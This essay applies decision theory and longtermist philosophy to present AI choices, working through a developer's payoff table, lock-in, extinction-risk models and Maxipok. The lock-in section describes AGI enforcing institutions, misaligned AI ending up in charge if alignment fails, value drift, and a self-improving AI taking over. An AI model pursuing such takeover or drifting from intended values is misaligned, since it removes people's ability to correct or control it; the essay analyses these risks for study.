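# Judging present AI decisions by long-run futures: option value, reversibility and robustness

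## The decision problem and a worked example

Some decisions about advanced artificial intelligence may shape human civilisation for centuries or far longer, and companies and governments have to make them before anyone can know which future they lead to. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has standard tools for comparing such options. Philosophers who write about the distant future have added ways of valuing whole futures, and planners of railways, energy systems and climate defences have developed procedures for when experts cannot agree on the odds.

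Such a decision can affect civilisation's trajectory, meaning the whole course it takes over the long run rather than its state at any one date. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argued that, from a global perspective, what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for the general trajectory along which our descendants develop. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws a trajectory as a curve of value over time. The height at each point is the value humanity realises at that moment, and the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. A policy that makes the next decade richer and every later century slightly worse raises the curve at first and lowers it afterwards, so it could easily reduce the total area. Ord notes that the curve represents only value, so anyone who believes in unbreakable moral rules has to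 account for them separately.

An action's effects in the distant future can outweigh its near-term effects even if they are much smaller per year. Greaves and MacAskill give a simple example in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. If civilisation has a 1% chance of lasting another billion years, its expected future is at least ten million years, or 100,000 centuries. An action's total effect after the first century then about equals its total effect during that century, even if its average effect per year is only a hundred-thousandth as large. They call this a very low bar. Whether anyone can deliberately meet it so far in advance is a separate question, and a harder one to answer.

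### The decisions in question

The most visible of these decisions at present is how fast to develop more capable systems. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Townhall's column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) welcomed a White House accord on AI safety, partly because it said the accord prevented a complete stall that would let China catch up. It urged the companies to use their computing power to cure disease.

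Deciding when to deploy a model is separate from deciding how fast to develop it, since a company can finish a model without releasing it. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American law to let a regulator ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous. A developer must also decide whether to release a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of strangers have copied.

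The remaining decisions are about law and power. Societies will have to decide what rights AI systems get, such as whether they may own property or refuse a task, and who governs the most capable systems. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) lists AI rights and the governance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task) among the areas where work now could steer the trajectory. A legal status or governing body can outlast the people who set it up, and later generations may find it hard to change, even though these choices may look less urgent now than a training run.

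### Actions, futures and payoffs

Any of these decisions can go wrong if we take the obvious approach of forecasting the most likely future and picking the action that suits it best. A walk in uncertain weather illustrates the problem.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker thinks that rain has a probability of 0.6 and must decide whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she stays dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 to her. If she leaves it, she gets 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Now suppose that she minds the rain less, so that taking the umbrella is worth 4, and leaving it is worth 2 if it rains and 8 if it does not. She still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 on average, so she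 should leave it. The better choice changed even though the probability of rain did not, because it also depends on how much she would lose by choosing wrongly in each kind of weather.

Decision theorists set such problems out as a table. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, describes the usual form: the rows are the actions open to the person choosing, the columns are the possible states of the world that lie outside that person's control, and each cell holds the outcome of one action in one state. The columns must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. A number in each cell, the payoff, measures how good that outcome is. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

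EV(A) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₘvₘ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first state and v₁ is the payoff of action A in that state, and so on for all m states. Most decision theorists write "expected utility", and many of them use "utility" to mean only how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. The arithmetic is the same when the payoffs measure how good a future is for everyone.

The umbrella example also shows that payoffs must capture the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. Their order from best to worst is not enough, since it was the same for both versions of the walker. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because adding 50 to every payoff, or doubling them all, would not change any comparison of expected values.

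### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities for a roulette wheel can be worked out from the number of slots, and insurers can count past fires. There are no past superintelligences to count, so a probability that one will escape control is a judgement. Thoma lists terms that some writers use for these differences: "risk" where objective probabilities are known, "uncertainty" where a person can at least form a judgement of them, "ignorance" where the person cannot, and "ambiguity" where the person can for some states but not others. Usage varies a good deal, and Thoma uses "uncertainty" for all these cases.

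A more serious case is deep uncertainty, in which well-informed people can list the possible futures but cannot agree on their probabilities or justify them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines the term more broadly, to include disputes over how the system works and how to value the results. The DMDU Society, a professional association for the field, adds disputes over which consequences to consider. The narrower definition is more convenient here because it separates disagreement about probabilities from disagreement about payoffs, and the two probably need different remedies.

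The table may also lack a column, which is worse. Unawareness means not having conceived of some possible consequence, which is different from having thought of it and being unsure how likely it is. The planners of the Channel Tunnel had a milder version of this problem. Most of their studies left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by ferry operators, and their forecasts of passenger numbers were far too high. They could at least have thought of cheap flights, whereas a technology with no precedent may have some consequences that nobody alive could think of. A cautious analyst can add a column called "something else" and even guess its probability, but has no basis for filling in the payoffs.

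### A developer in the lead

We will use the following example to compare the methods. Every number in it is invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

One developer leads the field and must choose how to go on. There are three possible futures. In the first, safety is easy: known methods keep even very capable systems under control, and no competitor is near. In the second, safety is hard, so that known methods fail on very capable systems, and again no competitor is near. In the third, a rival is close behind and takes less care, while the difficulty of safety lies somewhere in the middle. (In the real world safety could be hard and a rival close at the same time. The example leaves that combination out to keep the columns from overlapping.)

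| Action | Safety is easy | Safety is hard | A rival is close behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed at full speed | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Advance alone in tested stages | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Verified international moratorium | 40 | 55 | 35 |

Each payoff measures the value of the whole trajectory, from 0 for an existential catastrophe to 100 for the best future in the table. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future.

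At full speed, the developer trains and releases each system as soon as it can. If safety is easy, the world gets the benefits early and loses nothing from the haste. If safety is hard, the developer learns this only after losing control of a system. If a rival is close, the developer builds the system first, with rushed precautions that are still better than the rival's would have been, and the future has a mediocre value of 60.

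A developer that advances alone in stages tests each system and builds the next one only if the results are satisfactory. Other developers don't have to do the same. Where safety is easy, the tests find nothing serious but take time and cause the developer to miss opportunities, so the payoff falls to 80. Where safety is hard, the tests catch many of the dangerous failures but miss some, so the payoff is 50. Staging does worst when a rival is close, because the rival overtakes the developer while it stops to test, and the world ends up with the rival's system instead of the careful one.

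Under the moratorium, every country with capable developers agrees to stop, and inspectors check that they have stopped. If safety is easy, the moratorium scores 40, because people go without the benefits for a long time. The body that enforces the ban might also outlive its purpose and lead to lock-in, where some institution or distribution of power becomes effectively permanent. If safety is hard, the moratorium is the best of the three actions, because researchers gain years in which nobody trains a dangerous system. It scores only 55 because the agreement may collapse before they find a solution.

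With a rival close behind, the moratorium beats staging by 35 to 30 because it binds the rival too, so restraint no longer gives up the lead. The margin is thin because a rival that is nearly level has much to gain by cheating. The agreement would also be hard to reach. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. The example assumes this difficulty has been overcome, since it lists a verified moratorium as an available action.

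Now suppose that the developer gives the three futures probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in the order of the columns. The expected values are:

- Full speed: 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 60 = 62
- Tested stages: 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 61
- Moratorium: 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 55 + 0.2 × 35 = 43.5

Full speed scores highest, by one point. It is also the best action in the most likely future, so planning for that future alone would lead to the same choice. A small change in the probabilities ends this agreement. If five percentage points move from "safety is easy" to "safety is hard", the probabilities become 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. "Safety is easy" is still the most likely future, but full speed now scores 57 and tested stages score 59.5.

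Staging is not the best action in any of the three futures, so somebody who first settled on one future and then chose the best action for it would never choose staging. Yet staging has the highest expected value under the second set of probabilities, because it is tolerable in two futures whose best actions are quite different.

The calculation makes two simplifications. First, it describes the world very coarsely, with only three columns. Thoma reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce: a person may use a coarse table to the extent that she is justified in believing that a fully detailed one would lead her to the same choice. That belief would be hard to justify here, because only one point separates two of the actions. Second, the calculation uses the same probabilities in every row, as if the developer's choice had no influence on which future comes about. That seems doubtful for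 the third column, since a developer that races ahead may give others a reason to race after it. The general definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for such influence by using the probability of each outcome given the action. The example keeps the probabilities fixed so that the differences between methods stay easy to see.

Even if one accepts both simplifications, the table leaves three questions open. The first is where the payoffs come from. The table deducts twenty points for a few years of testing, which is a lot if the future may last for millions of years. Someone who thinks the delay trivial would write 99 in that cell, making staging clearly the best option. It is also unclear whether arriving sooner is better. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* argues that the value of faster progress depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity, about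 which very little is known.

The table also omits the developer's option to choose again after learning more. Each row is a single commitment, carried through to the end. But a developer that tests in stages may learn along the way that safety is easy and speed up, or that it is hard and press for a moratorium. A developer going at full speed may learn the same thing too late to use it. If so, 61 understates the value of staging, by an amount that depends on how much the tests can reveal and whether anyone is still free to act on the results.

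Moving about one and a half percentage points of probability from "safety is easy" to "safety is hard" is enough to put staging ahead of full speed, and it is difficult to imagine evidence that would fix either probability that precisely. If nobody can justify one set of probabilities over another, the rows have no single expected values to compare, and the developer needs another rule for choosing between them.

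## How a decision today could affect the distant future

The payoffs in the developer's table rest on the assumption that a choice made this decade will still matter long after the developer has gone, but most choices don't. If testing in stages means that people go without better medicine for three years and then catch up, the rest of the future is the same as it would have been without the delay. Two cells of the table can differ by more than that temporary loss only if the choice has some lasting effect.

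Persistence is how long an effect lasts. If there is a chance d in each century that something undoes the effect, it lasts about 1/d centuries on average, which is ten centuries if d is 10% and a million if d is one in a million. Contingency is whether the outcome depended on the decision or would have happened anyway. A law that forbids AI systems to own property might last ten thousand years, but the parliament that first passed it would have made almost no difference if every other parliament was about to pass the same law.

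Human extinction is the usual example of a persistent effect, but the distant future depends on it less than it seems to, because others might replace us. William MacAskill makes this argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that some species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. If these successors did as well as humans on average, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it first seems.

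MacAskill also requires that someone be able to foresee whether the effect is good or bad. A permanent change that is equally likely to help or harm by the same amount adds nothing to an action's expected value.

### Lock-in and ordinary path dependence

An outcome is path-dependent if it could easily have been different had earlier events gone another way. Sweden drove on the left until 1967 out of old habit, and then paid to switch sides. Later generations can likewise change most path-dependent outcomes if they accept the expense or disruption. Lock-in is much stronger, because its result is effectively permanent.

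*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines lock-in as an event before which there is notable uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and after which a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, so a change in public opinion about the future doesn't count. Extinction does, and so would a wave of space settlers who scatter so widely that nobody can ever coordinate them again.

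This definition doesn't depend on whether anyone *could* change the outcome, which is hard to judge when those in power have no wish to. Under it, a dictator who could step down at any time but never will has locked in his rule. The definition also allows much to change after the event. In MacAskill's example, the United States and China compete to become the dominant power once someone has built superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change many times, but which country won could still affect how good the distant future is.

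This flexibility has drawbacks. The definition draws no sharp line between lock-in and strong path dependence, because "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree. As Finnveden and colleagues admit, it also treats a rash decision to freeze somebody's current opinions the same way as a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind.

### How AI could make an institution permanent

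States have so far failed to last because foreigners invaded them, their leaders died, their own soldiers turned on them, or new technology favoured people with other values. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years before foreign armies destroyed it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that does any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove each of these causes. The paper claims only that this would be feasible, and says little about how likely anyone is to do it.

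An institution must first remember what it is for. A written constitution records only a little of what its founders thought, and judges have to guess the rest. An AGI could discuss thousands of hard cases with the founders, and their successors could store the whole AGI and consult it about problems the founders never met. Storage errors are easy to correct by keeping several copies. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a particular bit wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about three times in a million. An earthquake can destroy every copy in one building, so the copies must be far apart. The paper treats this step as solid, and it is probably the easiest to accept, since once the AGI exists the rest is close to ordinary engineering.

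Something must then act faithfully on the stored goals. Getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it for AGI. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. Human-level systems would be enough, their values would only need to match the intended ones approximately, and a dominant institution could test them for as long as it liked because it could stop anyone else from running less careful systems. That last point assumes that the institution is already dominant. A developer with a rival close behind has to align its systems while trying to stay ahead, and if alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge.

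Even a well-aligned system's values may drift. The system has to keep learning about the world, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, new experience could shift them. An institution could respond by starting a fresh copy of the original system for each big decision, or by having many systems with different histories vote. Voting removes random drift but not flaws that all the copies share, and copies of one system probably share most of their flaws. As a last resort, the institution could forbid the system any line of thought that might change its values, including much of philosophy. The paper calls alignment and drift the less certain parts of its case. It reports no credible objection to the possibility of total stability, but it can't show that it has covered every source of drift.

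They also raise the possibility that any institution that thinks hard enough about ethics ends up with much the same values, wherever it began. This would undermine contingency rather than persistence, and early choices would matter less, except for institutions that refused to do the thinking.

MacAskill describes how an AGI could enforce a constitution. A dominant power trains the AGI to uphold the constitution and gives it authority over every military and police system. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions still agree with it. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify that all the armed AI systems on both sides would obey it. He thinks better methods for reading the inner workings of neural networks could make this verification possible in principle. But each side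 would also have to be sure that the other had no hidden systems, and inspecting the known ones wouldn't show that.

Digital copies of a dictator would address both his death and the disloyalty of his subordinates. Forethought's essay gives the hypothetical example of Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a close imitation, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. It is less clear how much immortality alone would help a dictator keep power. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that without ageing the average dictator would hold power only four years longer. Presumably most dictators lose power in some other way before old age ends their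 rule, in which case loyal copies in the army would matter more than a long-lived leader.

Finally, the early division of space could fix the distribution of power even without a dictator. If defending a star system is far easier than conquering one, whoever gets there first can keep it. A "finders keepers" rule would then entrench the groups that were strongest when settlement began, and an auction would entrench the richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin soon after an explosion in AI capability, because sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's output. The doubtful premise is that defence would be so much easier than attack. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways past them, and nobody knows what weapons a far more advanced civilisation would have.

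The economist Robin Hanson doubts this whole account. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a reply to an earlier book by MacAskill, he argues that lock-in requires one power with stable values to impose its will everywhere. He thinks the only scenario that comes close is a single AI that improves itself explosively and takes over, which he finds unlikely. He adds that even that power would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This second objection does little to weaken the argument, since a billion years is more than long enough to matter for any decision made today. On the first objection, MacAskill's newer essay suggests treaties and a stable balance between well-defended powers as routes to lock-in that need no single ruler.

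MacAskill also argues that nobody needs all this technology at the outset. A government might secure itself for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure the next forty, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling, a regime needs seventeen of them to last a million years. With a 90% chance of surviving each period, it has about a 17% chance of surviving them all; with a 99% chance, it has about an 84% chance. So its survival has to be nearly certain in each period, which brings back the unsolved questions about alignment and drift.

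Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society could achieve that by stagnating. They put the chance that stability for a trillion years is feasible at 20% or more. MacAskill goes further and thinks events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have lasting, path-dependent effects. Part of his evidence is that popes, monarchs and dictators have repeatedly tried to wipe out rival beliefs. This is good evidence that people with the means will try, but it doesn't show whether they would succeed with tools that no ruler has yet had.

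### Why most effects fade

Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very distant future. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) examines the objection that these effects are too hard to predict to be the main basis for our decisions. Human societies may be chaotic, so that tiny errors in measuring the present grow until they ruin any forecast. Tarsney also notes that it is hard to find anyone who has successfully predicted the future even a few centuries ahead, let alone the effects of their own choices.

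In "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism", Christian Tarsney uses two simple models to compare an action aimed at the far future with one aimed at the near future. Both models assume that it is harder to make a predictable difference further into the future. The far-future action does well for anyone who maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs. On some plausible views of the world, though, its advantage comes largely from those probabilities, which Tarsney calls "Pascalian" after Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

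In a hypothetical example, someone is 99% sure that a policy's effects have a 10% chance of disappearing each century, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the figure is one in a million. The effects would last 10 centuries on average in the first case and 1,000,000 in the second, so their expected duration is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,010 centuries. About 10,000 of those centuries come from the possibility given a 1% chance.

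Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that the effects of most actions fade. Economists found that half a century after American bombing, the hardest-hit parts of Japan and Vietnam did not differ significantly from the least-hit parts in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. A few effects do seem to last, such as the damage the slave trade may have done to trust in parts of Africa, but researchers dispute many of these cases.

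These studies compare one district with another, so they would miss an effect on the whole world. Thorstad himself notes that the atomic bombing ended a major war. The studies also cover a period when every ruler eventually died and no constitution could enforce itself. They are therefore strong evidence about the long-run effects of ordinary policies, including most AI policies, but rather weak evidence about the effects of who controls the first AGI.

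His other main argument is that good and bad possibilities cancel out. The Roman sack of Carthage plainly changed history, but even now it is hard to say whether for better or worse. He borrows a formula from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson for how far to trust a noisy forecast. Before any forecast, the forecaster treats good and bad effects as equally likely. She should then multiply whatever value the forecast gives by

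D = 1 / (1 + variance of the forecast's error / variance of the prior)

where the prior is her range of expectations before she saw the forecast. If the error variance is 99 times the prior variance, D is 0.01, and a forecast of +100 justifies expecting only +1. (Whether ignorance should always take this symmetrical form is a matter for the later discussion of cluelessness.)

Thorstad allows that some decisions may escape these limits, such as the US Congress's decision to fund a survey of dangerous asteroids. The survey has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, for $70 million. It could affect the distant future just by helping to prevent one event this century, because extinction is permanent, so the case for it doesn't require a forecast of politics in the year 5000. On the lowest estimate of future population, he puts its cost at about $7 per expected future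 life. But his stated inputs (10¹³ future lives, one impact every 6,000 centuries and a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact causes extinction) give about $42,000, more than the several thousand dollars it takes to save a life through the best health charities. On his higher population estimates, the survey still costs far less per life than those charities.

A lock-in event would work in the same way. To judge a decision by its effect on lock-in, a planner has to forecast only as far as the event, perhaps a few decades, because the outcome would then stay in place for the remaining millions of years. She still has to know which outcome is better.

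### What preventing extinction is worth under constant risk

The chance that civilisation will not survive to benefit also limits the long-run value of an effect, even one that nothing ever reverses. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows how much difference this makes, using a model from Ord.

Let each century that humanity survives have the same value v, and let the risk of extinction in each century be r. Humanity gets the value of the tenth century only if it survives ten centuries in a row, which has probability (1 − r)¹⁰. Adding up all centuries gives the expected value of the future:

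V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gets v for this century and still has a future worth v(1 − r)/r ahead of it, and these add up to v/r. The value of the action is the extra chance of survival multiplied by what survival is worth:

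fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out. If r is 20%, cutting it by one tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the action is worth 0.1v. If r is 0.2%, the same proportional cut raises the chance by only 0.02 points, but survival is worth 500v, so the action is again worth 0.1v. A higher risk doesn't make a proportional cut more valuable, because the same risk recurs in every later century. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth no more than v, the value of one century.

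The obvious repairs help less than one might hope. Measuring the cut in percentage points weakens the case for people who think the risk is high, since a cut of 0.1 points is worth one-hundredth as much at a risk of 20% as at 0.2%. If the value of centuries grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth 10v, the value of the one-tenth cut rises to 0.5v when r is 20%. If every century is instead worth v, even an action that cut the risk by a tenth in all future centuries would be worth only five-ninths of v at the same r.

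Background risk also limits the value of improving the future. By the same formula, an institution that permanently made every century 1% better would be worth 0.04v if r were 20%, and about 10v if r were 0.1%. Lock-in, whether good or bad, therefore matters little when risk is high.

Allowing for other extinction risks can greatly change practical estimates. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) reworked a well-known estimate of the cost of saving a year of life by spending $250 billion on protection against engineered pandemics and similar threats. One version of the original estimate, which ignored other ways humanity might die out, gave $31 to $1,600. When he added a total risk of 20% per century, the range became $12,500 to $625,000. He also warns against confusing the risk in one century with the risk over the whole future. If the risk were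 constant, it would have to be about one in two million per century to give civilisation a 1% chance of lasting another billion years, the seemingly modest figure in the earlier example from Greaves and MacAskill.

### Whether the risk will fall

Few people who worry about extinction think that the risk will stay constant. They tend to believe that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", after which the risk will be low. Let the danger last N centuries at risk r and then drop to a lower risk s for good. *High risk, low reward* derives the value of cutting this century's risk by the fraction f:

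fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term covers the gains during the dangerous period and cannot exceed v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and can be very large. The table gives the total, in multiples of v, for a cut of one tenth when r is 20%.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
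|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value of the same action therefore varies more than a thousandfold, depending on how soon the danger ends and how safe the world is afterwards. It now also depends on the level of present risk. If the danger lasts two centuries, the second term grows as r rises to 50%, so up to that point a more pessimistic estimate makes prevention more valuable.

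Thorstad examined three reasons to expect existential risk to fall and found all of them weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they give little detail about how. One possibility is greater unity among nations, which would make governments count the deaths of foreigners. Since several countries have at least 5% of the world's population, this would give their governments at most twenty times as much reason to act, and he thinks the risk has to fall by far more than that.

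Leopold Aschenbrenner's more precise economic model has risk rising with consumption and falling with spending on safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a sensible society shifts workers and research towards safety, and the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he objects that the risks people fear most, from AI and engineered diseases, come much more from new technology than from consumption. He adds that safety research can create its own dangers. For example, a method of deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the cost to others.

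Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six from all causes. Settlement would offer less protection against a hostile superintelligence, because one that controlled the Earth would probably go after Mars too.

None of this shows that the risk will stay high, and even a modest probability that it will fall greatly raises the action's value. Someone who gives a 5% probability to the best cell in the table (two centuries of danger, then 0.01%) and 95% to constant risk should value the action at about 8v, eighty times its value under constant risk alone. A probability of 5% is hardly Pascalian, but it needs a justification. The most relevant one is not among the three Thorstad discusses. It is that AI itself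 might end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the risks, a possibility he sets aside in a footnote.

That body would closely resemble the dominant institution in *AGI and Lock-in*, which could survive for millions of years and stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction. The two disputes therefore depend on much the same facts. Anyone who thinks such an institution could never be stable loses one of the main reasons to expect extinction risk to fall very low and stay there. If it could be stable, whose values it holds matters a great deal, because it would control the future as well as keep it safe.

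## Comparing the value of long-run futures

Anyone helping to build an institution that may last for millions of years needs some idea of how good those years would be. The developer's table expresses this as a payoff between 0 and 100, but we need to define what that number means before multiplying it by a probability. In one of the essays in *Better Futures*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to compare the value of futures. On their definition, a near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and early extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future. Similarly, a payoff of 80 in the table means that the future in that cell is exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the best future and a 20% chance of catastrophe.

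Few people have firm opinions about such gambles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a rule that would make most of them unnecessary.

### Maxipok and what it leaves out

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, recommends that someone pursuing the impartial good follow a rule called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A developer who followed it would choose the action least likely to end in catastrophe and ignore whether the surviving future was worth 60 or 100. Bostrom meant Maxipok as a rule of thumb, and said it works best when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

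William MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that this condition probably fails. They measure each action against a baseline in which the decision-maker simply wastes the time or money she controls. The gain from an action x is then

ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe under action x, and K_x is the expected value of the future if the action is taken and no catastrophe happens. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. Since a catastrophe counts as zero, the expected value of the action is P_x × K_x, and the formula splits the difference between this and P_b × K_b into two parts. The first is the action's existential impact, which is the change in the probability of survival multiplied by the baseline value of survival, or (P_x − P_b) × K_b. The second is its trajectory impact, which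 is the change in the value of a surviving future multiplied by the probability of survival under the action, or P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The two parts can have opposite signs. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, small terrorist groups can make weapons that would kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce moral and cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. With K_b set to 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Forming the world government is therefore worse by 0.04, but governments following Maxipok would still form it.

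The result holds only if the danger is brief. If the 1% risk would otherwise recur every century and the world government removed it for good, the chance of surviving without that government would be 95.1% after five centuries and 94.1% after six. From the sixth century on, a certain future at 95% of its value would be the better bet. The example shows that following Maxipok can lead to the wrong choice, but judging a real proposal for a world government would also require a forecast of later risks.

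The developer's choice can be split in the same way. Take full speed as the baseline, and suppose that the payoff of 50 for staging when safety is hard represents a five-in-eight chance of a future worth 80 and a three-in-eight chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that these two actions risk catastrophe only when safety is hard. Under the original probabilities, full speed gives a 0.7 chance of survival, and its surviving futures are worth 88.6 on average. Staging raises the chance of survival to 0.8875, an existential impact of +16.6, but lowers the average value of survival to 68.7, a trajectory impact of −17.6. The two impacts add up to −1, the difference between the expected values of staging (61) and full speed (62) in the original calculation. Under Maxipok, the developer would choose staging over full speed, even though full speed has the higher expected value.

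### Why futures might fall into two clusters

Maxipok would be nearly right if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing anyone did could move the future out of those two clusters. K_x would then barely differ from K_b, and trajectory impact would be too small to matter. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. It looks doubtful because a permanent dictator might use his power for great good, great evil or anything in between. But they think three arguments for it deserve a reply.

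Bostrom has suggested that many civilisations, once good enough, would converge towards the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation able to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%.

Growing wealth is one reason to expect people to devote a larger share of their resources to doing good. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. Each extra unit she spends on herself adds less satisfaction than the last, while each unit she spends on doing good adds the same amount. If f(x) is the square root of x and g(y) is only 0.001y, she will spend 250,000 on herself and everything beyond that on doing good. With a fortune of a billion, that is 99.975% of it. A sufficiently rich civilisation would therefore spend most of its wealth on doing good, even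 if its members had only a faint wish to do so.

However, some selfish desires may not level off. One person might want to live as long as possible, and another might want to collect star systems the way people now collect stamps. Someone who wants only to be the richest person alive needs no more wealth after getting there, but if many people want this, they can use any amount of wealth competing for it. People who do spend on morality may have the wrong moral views and, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to their god. A dictator could also refuse to hear moral arguments. The wealth argument therefore gives some reason to expect that people will pursue what they believe is good, but Dichotomy also requires their beliefs to converge.

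**Bounded value.** If there is a limit to how good a future can be, and it is low enough, most futures that avoid disaster will come close to it. This fits many people's intuitions. In one example, a hundred billion people live in freedom and great happiness, without war or needless suffering. MacAskill and Assadi can think of no future so good that they would give up a guarantee of this one for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A limit also stops tiny probabilities of enormous rewards from dominating every decision.

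The limit on value would have to be in a narrow range, low enough for most futures to approach it but high enough that the present world is still far below it. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains many alien civilisations, humanity can move the total only a little way along the curve. Any smooth curve is almost straight over such a short distance, so in practice value would behave as if it had no limit.

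Suffering causes more trouble because badness probably has no limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so if one happy solar system is already close to the best possible, a cosmos devoted to misery would be more than 10²² times as bad as that solar system is good. Anyone who put the chance of such a cosmos at more than about one in 10²² would have to conclude that human survival is bad in expectation, which is the opposite of what Maxipok's defenders want.

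**The extreme superiority of the best.** The best use of matter and energy, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", may produce over a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. If so, a civilisation that made something else would score close to zero, however pleasant it seemed.

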